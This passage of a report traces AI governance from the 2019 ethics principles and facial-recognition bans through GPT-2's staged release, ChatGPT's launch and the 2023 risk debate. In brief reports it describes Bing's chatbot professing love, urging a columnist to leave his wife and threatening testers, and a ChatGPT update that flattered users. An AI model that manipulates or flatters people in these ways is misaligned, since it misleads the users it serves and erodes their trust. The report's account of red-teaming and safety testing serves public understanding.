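| Published or adopted | April 2019 | May 2019 | November 2021 |
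| Drafters | 52 experts appointed by the European Commission | More than 50 experts from governments, business, unions and universities | 24 experts, then government negotiators |
| Openness | Public comment on a draft from 18 December 2018 to 1 February 2019, with over 500 responses | Mainly through the organisations represented in the expert group | Online questionnaire and regional meetings in 2020 |
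| Output | Seven requirements for "trustworthy AI" and a checklist | Five principles and five recommendations to governments | Values, principles and advice on areas of policy |
| Support | The expert group | 42 governments | 193 member states |
| Legal force | None | Not binding | Not binding, though states report on what they have done |

The EU process was the most open of the three to written comment, but the hardest argument took place inside the expert group. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of its members, described it in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day the guidelines came out. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, such as weapons that kill without human control and government scoring of citizens. Other members, many of them from industry, wanted the phrase removed, and the published text uses "critical concerns"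 instead. Metzinger called the outcome "ethics washing", meaning that companies encourage ethical debate to delay binding law. The final guidelines mentioned superintelligence only in a footnote, which noted that many people thought it unrealistic.

The OECD text was important because of who signed it. The United States backed it, and a month later the G20 group of large economies adopted principles drawn from it. Under the OECD text, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle, and each government decides what that requires.

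UNESCO's recommendation was the only one of these texts with nearly worldwide support, and it was more direct in places. It says that states should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China adopted it but kept its camera networks. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not take part in the vote.

### Facial recognition

Police were using AI on the public long before any of these groups met. In 2001, the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, began building a facial recognition system, and police in nearby Tampa scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl. Civil liberties groups objected at once, but for years nothing like a public decision followed.

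In October 2016 researchers at Georgetown University's law school estimated that police could search the faces of half of all American adults, largely because many states let them search driving licence photographs. The researchers found 52 agencies that were using or had used face recognition, only one of which had obtained a legislature's approval for its policy. In the White House report, published six days earlier, the National Science and Technology Council had hoped that AI would improve policing, bail and sentencing, and had advised care to avoid bias.

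In February 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published "Gender Shades", the study that changed the debate. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each face by sex and skin type. They then used commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ to classify each face as male or female.

| Error rate | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
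|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

These figures measure errors in guessing a person's sex, not in matching a face to a police photograph. They did show that companies were selling products without checking, or at least without telling buyers, how badly those products worked for some people. In December 2019 the US government's standards institute tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones, though the most accurate showed much smaller gaps.

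The publicity led the three companies to cut their errors on darker-skinned women sharply, as Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found when they repeated the test. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, was selling its software to police and misclassified about 31 per cent of these women.

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance also required departments to seek the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. It did not apply to private businesses or federal agencies. Opponents argued that police would lose a useful tool and that the city should regulate it or wait for it to improve.

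That disagreement was about what the harm was. A temporary halt is enough if the harm is that the software misidentifies Black people, since better software would fix that. But if the harm is that the state can follow anyone through a city, better software makes it worse. Gender Shades supports only the first objection. San Francisco's ban relied heavily on the second, which residents could judge without any test of accuracy and could have judged in 2001.

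San Francisco's decision came eighteen years after police in the United States began using facial recognition, but the city's own police said they had only tested the technology and were not yet using it. Other cities followed, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, in January 2020, 43 years after its council had set rules for recombinant DNA. That month, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop's security video.

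### Press coverage after 2018

Facial recognition also featured in news coverage of AI governance. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (Nguyen and Hekman, 2022) examined 3,098 articles on AI that The New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. A program sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary. The group on governance grew from 2 articles in 2012 to 84 in 2019, and its most typical words included "facial", "recognition", "privacy" and "law". About seven in ten of its articles mentioned bias.

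The total number of articles peaked in 2018 and then fell. Nguyen and Hekman suggest a cycle of hype like the earlier one around "big data". The pandemic may explain some of the fall in 2020, but the decline had already started. The finding covers four outlets with educated readers, and Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, limit it to quality English-language media. Nguyen and Hekman also searched for only four risks: bias, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation, so their results offer little evidence about the fear of losing control.

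Articles became more critical over the decade, but companies still supplied much of the material. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied eight months of coverage in six British outlets and found that most articles were prompted by industry concerns and that industry was the largest group of sources. *Contending Frames*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the share of AI articles about an economic gold rush peaked in 2018, while talk of killer robots, once nearly as common as talk of competition, became the rarest of the four themes it tracked. So the quality press was paying less attention to AI while laboratories were building the models that led to ChatGPT.

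### Groundwork for law, or a substitute for it

Defenders of the principles can argue that Metzinger was too pessimistic, because in Europe the non-binding principles did not prevent binding law and probably helped it. The Commission drew on its experts' seven requirements when it consulted on legislation in 2020. The resulting AI Act bans social scoring, which Metzinger had failed to keep as a red line, and its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Officials who had spent two years arguing over what "transparency" or "human oversight" meant were also better placed to write clauses about them.

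The process was slow, however. The Act came into force in August 2024, more than five years after the guidelines and 20 months after the release of ChatGPT. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition 15 months after Gender Shades was published, without needing an international declaration first. That was far easier than regulating an industry across 27 countries, but it shows that a public body could decide quickly when it had a specific use to consider and the power to forbid it.

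The criticism that principles took the place of decisions is strongest where no legislature acted on them. Google published AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, and promised not to build AI for weapons. It was free to drop the promise, and did so in February 2025. The Asilomar signatories had promised care with advanced AI and cooperation on safety, and several went on to run competing laboratories. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute quoted its own principle that advanced AI should be planned for with commensurate care, and complained that this was not happening.

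Nothing stronger may have been available. In 2017 few politicians would have voted to license systems that experts expected to be decades away, and a text that named existential risk may have made later laws easier to propose. But the Montreal workshops had already produced a demand for pre-release tests that public authorities could inspect, and that demand did not depend on any forecast. Before ChatGPT came out, no government legally required such tests for general-purpose AI.

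## How companies decided on release, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT

Language models are programs that learn to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. They had no legal tests to pass, so each company decided for itself when to release them. In 2019 OpenAI was unusually open about its decision on GPT-2, publishing both its reasons and its doubts. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT so quietly that some of its own safety staff did not notice.

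### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though a good sample usually took a few tries and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version and withhold the full model, its training data and the training code. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

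OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce GPT-2. By withholding the full model, it hoped to limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish. It called this an experiment, admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right, and gave an email address for anyone who wanted to discuss it.

Three months later, OpenAI adopted a plan to release the rest of GPT-2 in stages. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes this as a change from OpenAI's first position of simply withholding the full model.

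| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | The full model might help people deceive or abuse others at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Less risky than the full model, and many others could already build something similar |
| August | 774 million | 50% | No malicious use found, several useful applications |
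| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Only slightly more convincing than the August version, no strong evidence of misuse |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions with outside partners. By August it had four: Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of readers in one Cornell group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times. A person had chosen the samples, as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects that selection as well as the model's writing. Middlebury's researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and got usable propaganda for all four ideologies.

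These studies showed what people could do with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. This is weak evidence of safety, because anyone could run the published versions on their own computer without OpenAI seeing what they did. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

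OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to use alone. If a website received a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, the detector would catch 9,500 of those. If it also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the human posts, it would flag 49,500 of them, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2, and the average scores rose with model size, from 6.07 out of ten to 6.72 and then 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more inclined to go ahead with the final release. This reasoning was sensible for a single decision but is dangerous as a standing rule, because each release becomes the baseline for the next, and many small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept.

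### Precaution or publicity

Many researchers thought OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. According to The Next Web, the company briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so that alarming stories appeared together on 14 February. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the widely used AI software Keras, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative.

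The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2019) criticized OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 at length on his blog. He thought OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried, but also that the company had a history of using its blog to win coverage for immature work. His better argument, which didn't depend on OpenAI's motives, was that GPT-2 was an ordinary advance that any of dozens of laboratories might produce within a month or two, so keeping it private would achieve nothing.

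Lipton was partly right. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had helped build an open copy. But it took longer than Lipton expected. On 20 August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. Cohen objected that even this delay did harm, because a model is often the best tool for detecting the text it generates.

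KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) sets out the theory that OpenAI delayed the model's full release for publicity, but notes that OpenAI had not explained how it dealt with journalists. Nobody has since settled what the motive was. CSET credits the delay with starting the debate over publication norms, the shared expectations about which AI research to publish and when. The Allen Institute for AI and the company Hugging Face also adopted staged releases, and OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media in June. Oren Etzioni, the sceptic of 2016, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

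Mostly AI researchers took part in this discussion, along with some security experts and officials. They could influence when OpenAI released the model and at what size, but they had no vote. Newspaper readers mainly read that a laboratory had built something too dangerous to publish, and few probably heard in November that the laboratory had published it.

### GPT-3 and controlled access

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI never published it for download. From June it offered access through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive the result. Applicants joined a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed their products before launch. By then OpenAI had set up a profit-making arm and taken a billion dollars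 from Microsoft. In September Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to the model itself. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021.

OpenAI gave three reasons for the API: it would bring in money for research, small companies could not run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off customers who caused harm. The ability to cut off customers was an improvement on the release of GPT-2, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the file of learned parameters, after publishing them. Sometimes the developer doesn't even choose when the weights become public. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer planned to host the model first and release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

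Controlled access also let OpenAI see how people misused the model. In March 2022 it reported that it had worried most about political disinformation but had also found misuse it had not expected or had underestimated, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

Outsiders could examine GPT-3 only on OpenAI's terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by a large group of Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors choose who received early access. One reason was that auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish embarrassing results. OpenAI continued to choose its own early testers.

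### Two disputes at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-author of the Gender Shades study and co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The title refers to their view that a language model strings words together according to probability, without understanding them. Readers then supply the meaning and may trust the text too much. The paper also warned about the energy used in training, and about collections of text so large that nobody can document the prejudices in them. Bender, Gebru and their colleagues wanted developers to weigh these risks before they started to build a model, whereas a staged release begins after the model is finished.

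Google's managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She replied with conditions for staying. On 2 December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, for breaking its rules on confidential documents. The paper appeared at a conference in March.

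The dispute brought the paper far more readers than such work usually gets, but much of the coverage was about how Google had treated Gebru. Google continued to decide for itself whether to build larger models. Researchers still disagree about whether language models understand anything, but the paper's warning about readers doesn't depend on the answer. An incident at Google soon illustrated that warning.

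Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was assigned to test whether LaMDA, the company's unreleased chatbot, produced hateful speech, and he came to believe it was sentient. The Washington Post reported his claim in June 2022. Google said its reviewers had found no support for it, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality, and dismissed him in July. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* attributes his belief to LaMDA's tendency to go along with suggestive questions.

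Millions of people read about LaMDA, but hardly anyone outside Google could test it. They had to judge it from a transcript that Lemoine had edited and Google's statement that he was wrong. Google's caution protected the public from LaMDA's mistakes but left people poorly equipped to discuss it, which is one of the better arguments for letting people try such systems.

### ChatGPT as a "research preview"

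OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. It had made the chatbot by further training a GPT-3.5 model, using people's preferences between answers. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. It asked users to report problems and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for its services.

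*The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) gives the fullest account of the preparations, based on interviews with four OpenAI employees. The team prepared much as it had for earlier releases. Staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, which is known as red-teaming, and trusted users had early access and sent comments. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that in "limited evaluations" the model seemed a bit more factual and safer than others.

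Neither the interviews nor the launch post mentions asking a government, or any members of the public other than testers, whether to release ChatGPT. The outside testers looked for faults in the product. Schools, which soon had to deal with essays written by ChatGPT, had no part in the decision.

Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the risk had seemed acceptable because GPT-3.5 was already available and produced the same unwanted outputs that testers found in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reasoned the same way in November 2019, judging a new release against the previous one. The reasoning was sound for the model itself, since Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making AI follow its users' intentions, said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models customers had used for almost a year. But those customers were mostly software developers, while ChatGPT was open to the general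 public, and risk also depends on how many people use a model and who they are. Agarwal later said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned problems OpenAI already knew about into critical ones.

The company did not expect ChatGPT to be so popular. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison (2023), reported that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million people had used it within five days. The same passage mentions the safety staff who did not realise the launch had happened. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, said in 2024 that the board had learned of the launch from Twitter.

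The Atlantic also reported that OpenAI's leaders had hurried the launch after hearing rumours that Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, was preparing its own chatbot. By then, OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, and had an internal committee to approve its deployment. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman failed to tell the board.

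### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest step in a policy of iterative deployment. In February 2023 OpenAI defended that policy in a statement on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which it means AI systems generally smarter than people. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so nobody can plan for it well in the abstract.
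- People and governments understand a system's benefits and harms better once they have experienced them.
- Mistakes with weaker systems do less damage, so it is better to make them early.
- A gradual series of releases gives society time to adapt and to write rules, whereas a single late release of a very powerful system may leave only one chance to get it right.

A company that keeps its systems secret until they are perfect may therefore be acting less safely than one that releases them with faults. OpenAI added that it would change its plans significantly if the harms of release began to outweigh the benefits.

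Hugh Zhang had made a related argument about GPT-2 in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. People feared that Photoshop would flood the world with convincing fake pictures, he wrote, but society came through almost unharmed because everybody knows that Photoshop exists. The comparison works well for deception, which is less effective on people who expect it. It is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because knowing about the model doesn't protect the victims.

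Iterative deployment is also a serious answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since small trials can reveal some of a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 supports this, as does the public debate that followed ChatGPT's release, which was far larger than any prompted by the previous decade's warnings.

The policy assumes that AI improves continuously, so that lessons from one system apply to the next. OpenAI made this assumption explicit in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. If a new model has a dangerous ability that the last one lacked, experience with the last one may be little help. OpenAI called ChatGPT's release "a Rorschach test for many in the field", because people judged it by whether they expected smooth progress or sudden jumps.

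Society also has to learn faster than companies release new models. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and few legislatures could hold hearings and pass a law in that time. GPT-4 already existed when the public first tried ChatGPT, so people were getting used to a system that OpenAI had surpassed. And a public release comes too late for anyone to learn from it about the risks of internal deployment, which became much more important in 2026.

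### Why release is hard to undo

ChatGPT's release was supposed to be an experiment that would inform a decision about AI. Such a trial is useful only if the people running it can stop, but the release soon gave the people who would make that decision reasons to continue. Within about three months of the launch, Heaven reported, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and an alliance with the consultancy Bain, and investors were pouring money into competitors.

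Companies can reverse some releases. In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days of complaints that it produced authoritative-sounding nonsense. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, only days after releasing it. These releases were easier to reverse because Galactica had few committed users and OpenAI could restore the previous version of ChatGPT. But when OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI did not retire the model from ChatGPT until February 2026.

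Competition makes it even harder for a company to withhold a model. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to the public in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Withholding Claude had become less useful because other companies had released their own systems.

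OpenAI later allowed for the same pressure in its safety framework. Under the April 2025 update, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". A competitor's release, as well as OpenAI's own, could now raise the baseline for acceptable risk.

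### Who learns and who decides

However much people learn from iterative deployment, the developer still chooses what to release and when. Users can report a bad answer or stop using the product, but neither gives them a say in whether the next model comes out. The product can also harm people who never use it, such as the targets of a fraudster who writes messages with it. Iterative deployment produces what this report calls public attention and user feedback, which can inform public deliberation but do not replace it.

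OpenAI has partly accepted this in its own statements. In February 2023 it called for "public consultation for major decisions" about AGI and for independent audits before new releases. By 2025 it had funded experiments in democratic decision-making and invited comments on its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave. These consultations covered the models' behaviour, and the company still decided whether to release them.

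The 2025 statement also reinterpreted the delay of GPT-2 as the product of an outdated belief that AGI would arrive in a single leap. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the original wording, in which OpenAI called its earlier caution "disproportionate"; the current version uses "outsized". Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, who had helped to write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He argued that the staged release had been iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and had never depended on a belief in sudden leaps. He also feared that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow down. The record of 2019 supports his description of the release, since OpenAI released four sizes of the model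 in turn and published what it had learned.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, came closer to Brundage's version. He wrote that the nervousness about GPT-2 had been "a misplaced worry" but had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. The worry was clearly excessive for GPT-2 itself, but the kind of misuse that researchers anticipated in 2019 did occur with OpenAI's later models. In May 2024 the company reported that covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used them, though without gaining much of an audience.

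In the same statement, Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes and not only by AI laboratories. He expected that developers would at times have to work with governments to solve serious safety problems before going further. The Decoder noted that his principles reserve OpenAI's right to change course. That September, Chris Lehane (2026) went further on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asking Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. Such a law would give elected politicians, whom OpenAI had not consulted before releasing ChatGPT nearly four years earlier, some control over the conditions of release.

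## The debate that followed ChatGPT, 2023

Within six months of ChatGPT's release, the argument about AI risk had reached front pages and the US Senate.

### From Bing to the extinction statement

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft gave testers a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Nine days later Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The chatbot had also threatened other testers. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, limited each conversation to five questions, and began relaxing the limit within days. In March it revealed that the model was a version of GPT-4, so testers had been using OpenAI's strongest system for five weeks before OpenAI announced it.

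OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had helped look for dangerous behaviour in the model, and OpenAI published many of the findings. But it withheld the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition as one reason. The White House's advisers had warned in 2016 that competition might make companies secretive.

On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers would spend the time writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also called for regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It asked whether people should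 automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation, and said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This was a call for public deliberation, but the letter did not say how the public should take part.

More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. Elon Musk, who registered his own AI company that month, also signed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and enforce the ban by military means if necessary.

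Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots" objected for a different reason. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes their reply as a call to focus on concrete, short-term risks. They blamed present harms on the people and companies deploying these systems, and asked for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and label machine-made text and images.

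No leading laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about what needed pausing, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Italy's data protection authority was the only Western regulator to stop a chatbot that spring, citing privacy concerns and the lack of an age check. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks and restored it after making changes.

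On 1 May The New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, had left Google to speak freely about the risks. He had not signed the letter, but he told the newspaper that companies should not scale the technology up further until they knew whether they could control it. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed this. The White House had set long-term risk aside in 2016 largely because experts gave similar estimates.

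Two weeks later, on 16 May, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of his own voice, which software had cloned, reading a text that ChatGPT had written. He said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake. The three witnesses disagreed about the remedy:

- Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence, with safety tests (for example, of whether a model can copy itself) and independent audits.
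- Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and opposed a new agency.
- Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines, and an international agency.

Altman's critics suspected that licences would mainly protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Time reported in June that OpenAI had been lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI Act. Congress passed no licensing law, and in May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

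On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the last and shortest of the spring's appeals, a single sentence calling on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as seriously as nuclear war and pandemics. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It could attract all of them because it proposed no specific policy. Signatories could support a ban, a licensing agency or more research funding, and the heads of the companies could sign it while continuing to develop AI.

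### What governments did

Washington's first formal response was a set of voluntary commitments, announced by the White House on 21 July, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to have insiders and outsiders test new models before release, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to guard unreleased model weights, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Nine more companies joined later. Most of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover GPT-4, and companies faced no penalty for breaking them.

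President Biden's executive order of 30 October went further. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any model then available was known to have used. They also had to hand over the results of their safety tests. For the largest American models, the government now had the access to pre-release tests that participants in the Montreal workshops had wanted, but the order gave nobody the power to block a release. The order also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and the effects of AI at work.

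Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the reporting duty after less than fifteen months. Repealing a statute would have required a vote of Congress, but Congress had not enacted any of the spring's proposals, so the president could end the duty on his own.

### What readers saw

Ryazanov and colleagues looked beyond The New York Times and similar papers to news with a wider readership. They searched 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Eight of the sites were American, five British and five Indian. The search covered the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI.

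Average coverage rose about sixfold after the launch, from 132 articles a month to 842, according to the counts in the body of the study, although its abstract gives the rise as tenfold. Only coverage on the Indian sites grew roughly tenfold. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the launch. About 1 per cent of Fox News's articles in the collection came from the first six months.

To see how the content changed, Ryazanov and colleagues ran a program over the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, labelling the kind of situation each sentence describes and the role each participant plays. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, for instance, the program labels the situation as a warning, the artists as the speaker and the images as the topic. The share of labels for statements and quotations rose, as did the share for people in positions of leadership. The researchers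 conclude that experts, executives and politicians had become more prominent, though they did not count who was speaking.

The share of articles with at least one danger-related label also rose, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became about three times as common relative to everything else. Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the threat or something else, such as a defence against one.

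| Share of danger-related sentences | Reader | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the source of the danger | First | 35% | 64% |
| | Second | 31% | 67.5% |
| The threat from AI is broad or unspecified | First | 13% | 28% |
| | Second | 16% | 30.5% |

Much of the increase came from mentions of specific abuses such as fraud, and much from vague references to "AI risks". The share of AI articles mentioning artificial general intelligence stayed at about 1.9 per cent, but the number rose from 15 to 100 because there were so many more articles. An ordinary reader of the news was therefore several times more likely than before to come across the subject.

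The study cannot establish what caused the change. The period it covers ended on 31 May 2023, so the second half includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure, the hearing and the first reports of the extinction statement. Some of the extra warnings presumably came from coverage of those events rather than from a reaction to ChatGPT itself.

Outside the English-speaking press, Bruinsma and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards, the articles emphasized short-term risks more. The sample is small and covers only one country, but it suggests that the debate had grown without being led by elected politicians, let alone residents.

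### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, a Washington Post article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that replies mainly to *Nature*, appeals to the risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't answer the complaint that attention is limited and that people harmed by biased or fraudulent systems now are getting less of it.

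A House of Lords committee partly agreed with the critics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports the committee's view that fears of human extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe. The article adds a criticism from the global South that rich countries' talk of extinction attracts investment to the digital economy while poorer people suffer the harms. It cites disinformation in Kenya, which predates language models.

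The accusation depends on several causal steps, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes. In one version, extinction talk produces hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT's success alone could explain the investment, which could then explain the fear. In another, extinction talk makes technology executives the leading voices on regulation. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could well distract from current harms, but questions whether extinction talk made them prominent.

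Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks draws people's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, except for a control group that saw none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and serious those outcomes were.

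As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms rose slightly in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, and did not change reliably in the third, whereas the critics' argument implied that concern about these harms would fall. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

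The second experiment gave the critics some support, as people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi are therefore right that they found no consistent distraction, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. Participants also rated the potential impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, and it is hard to know what someone means by giving extinction and job losses similar scores.

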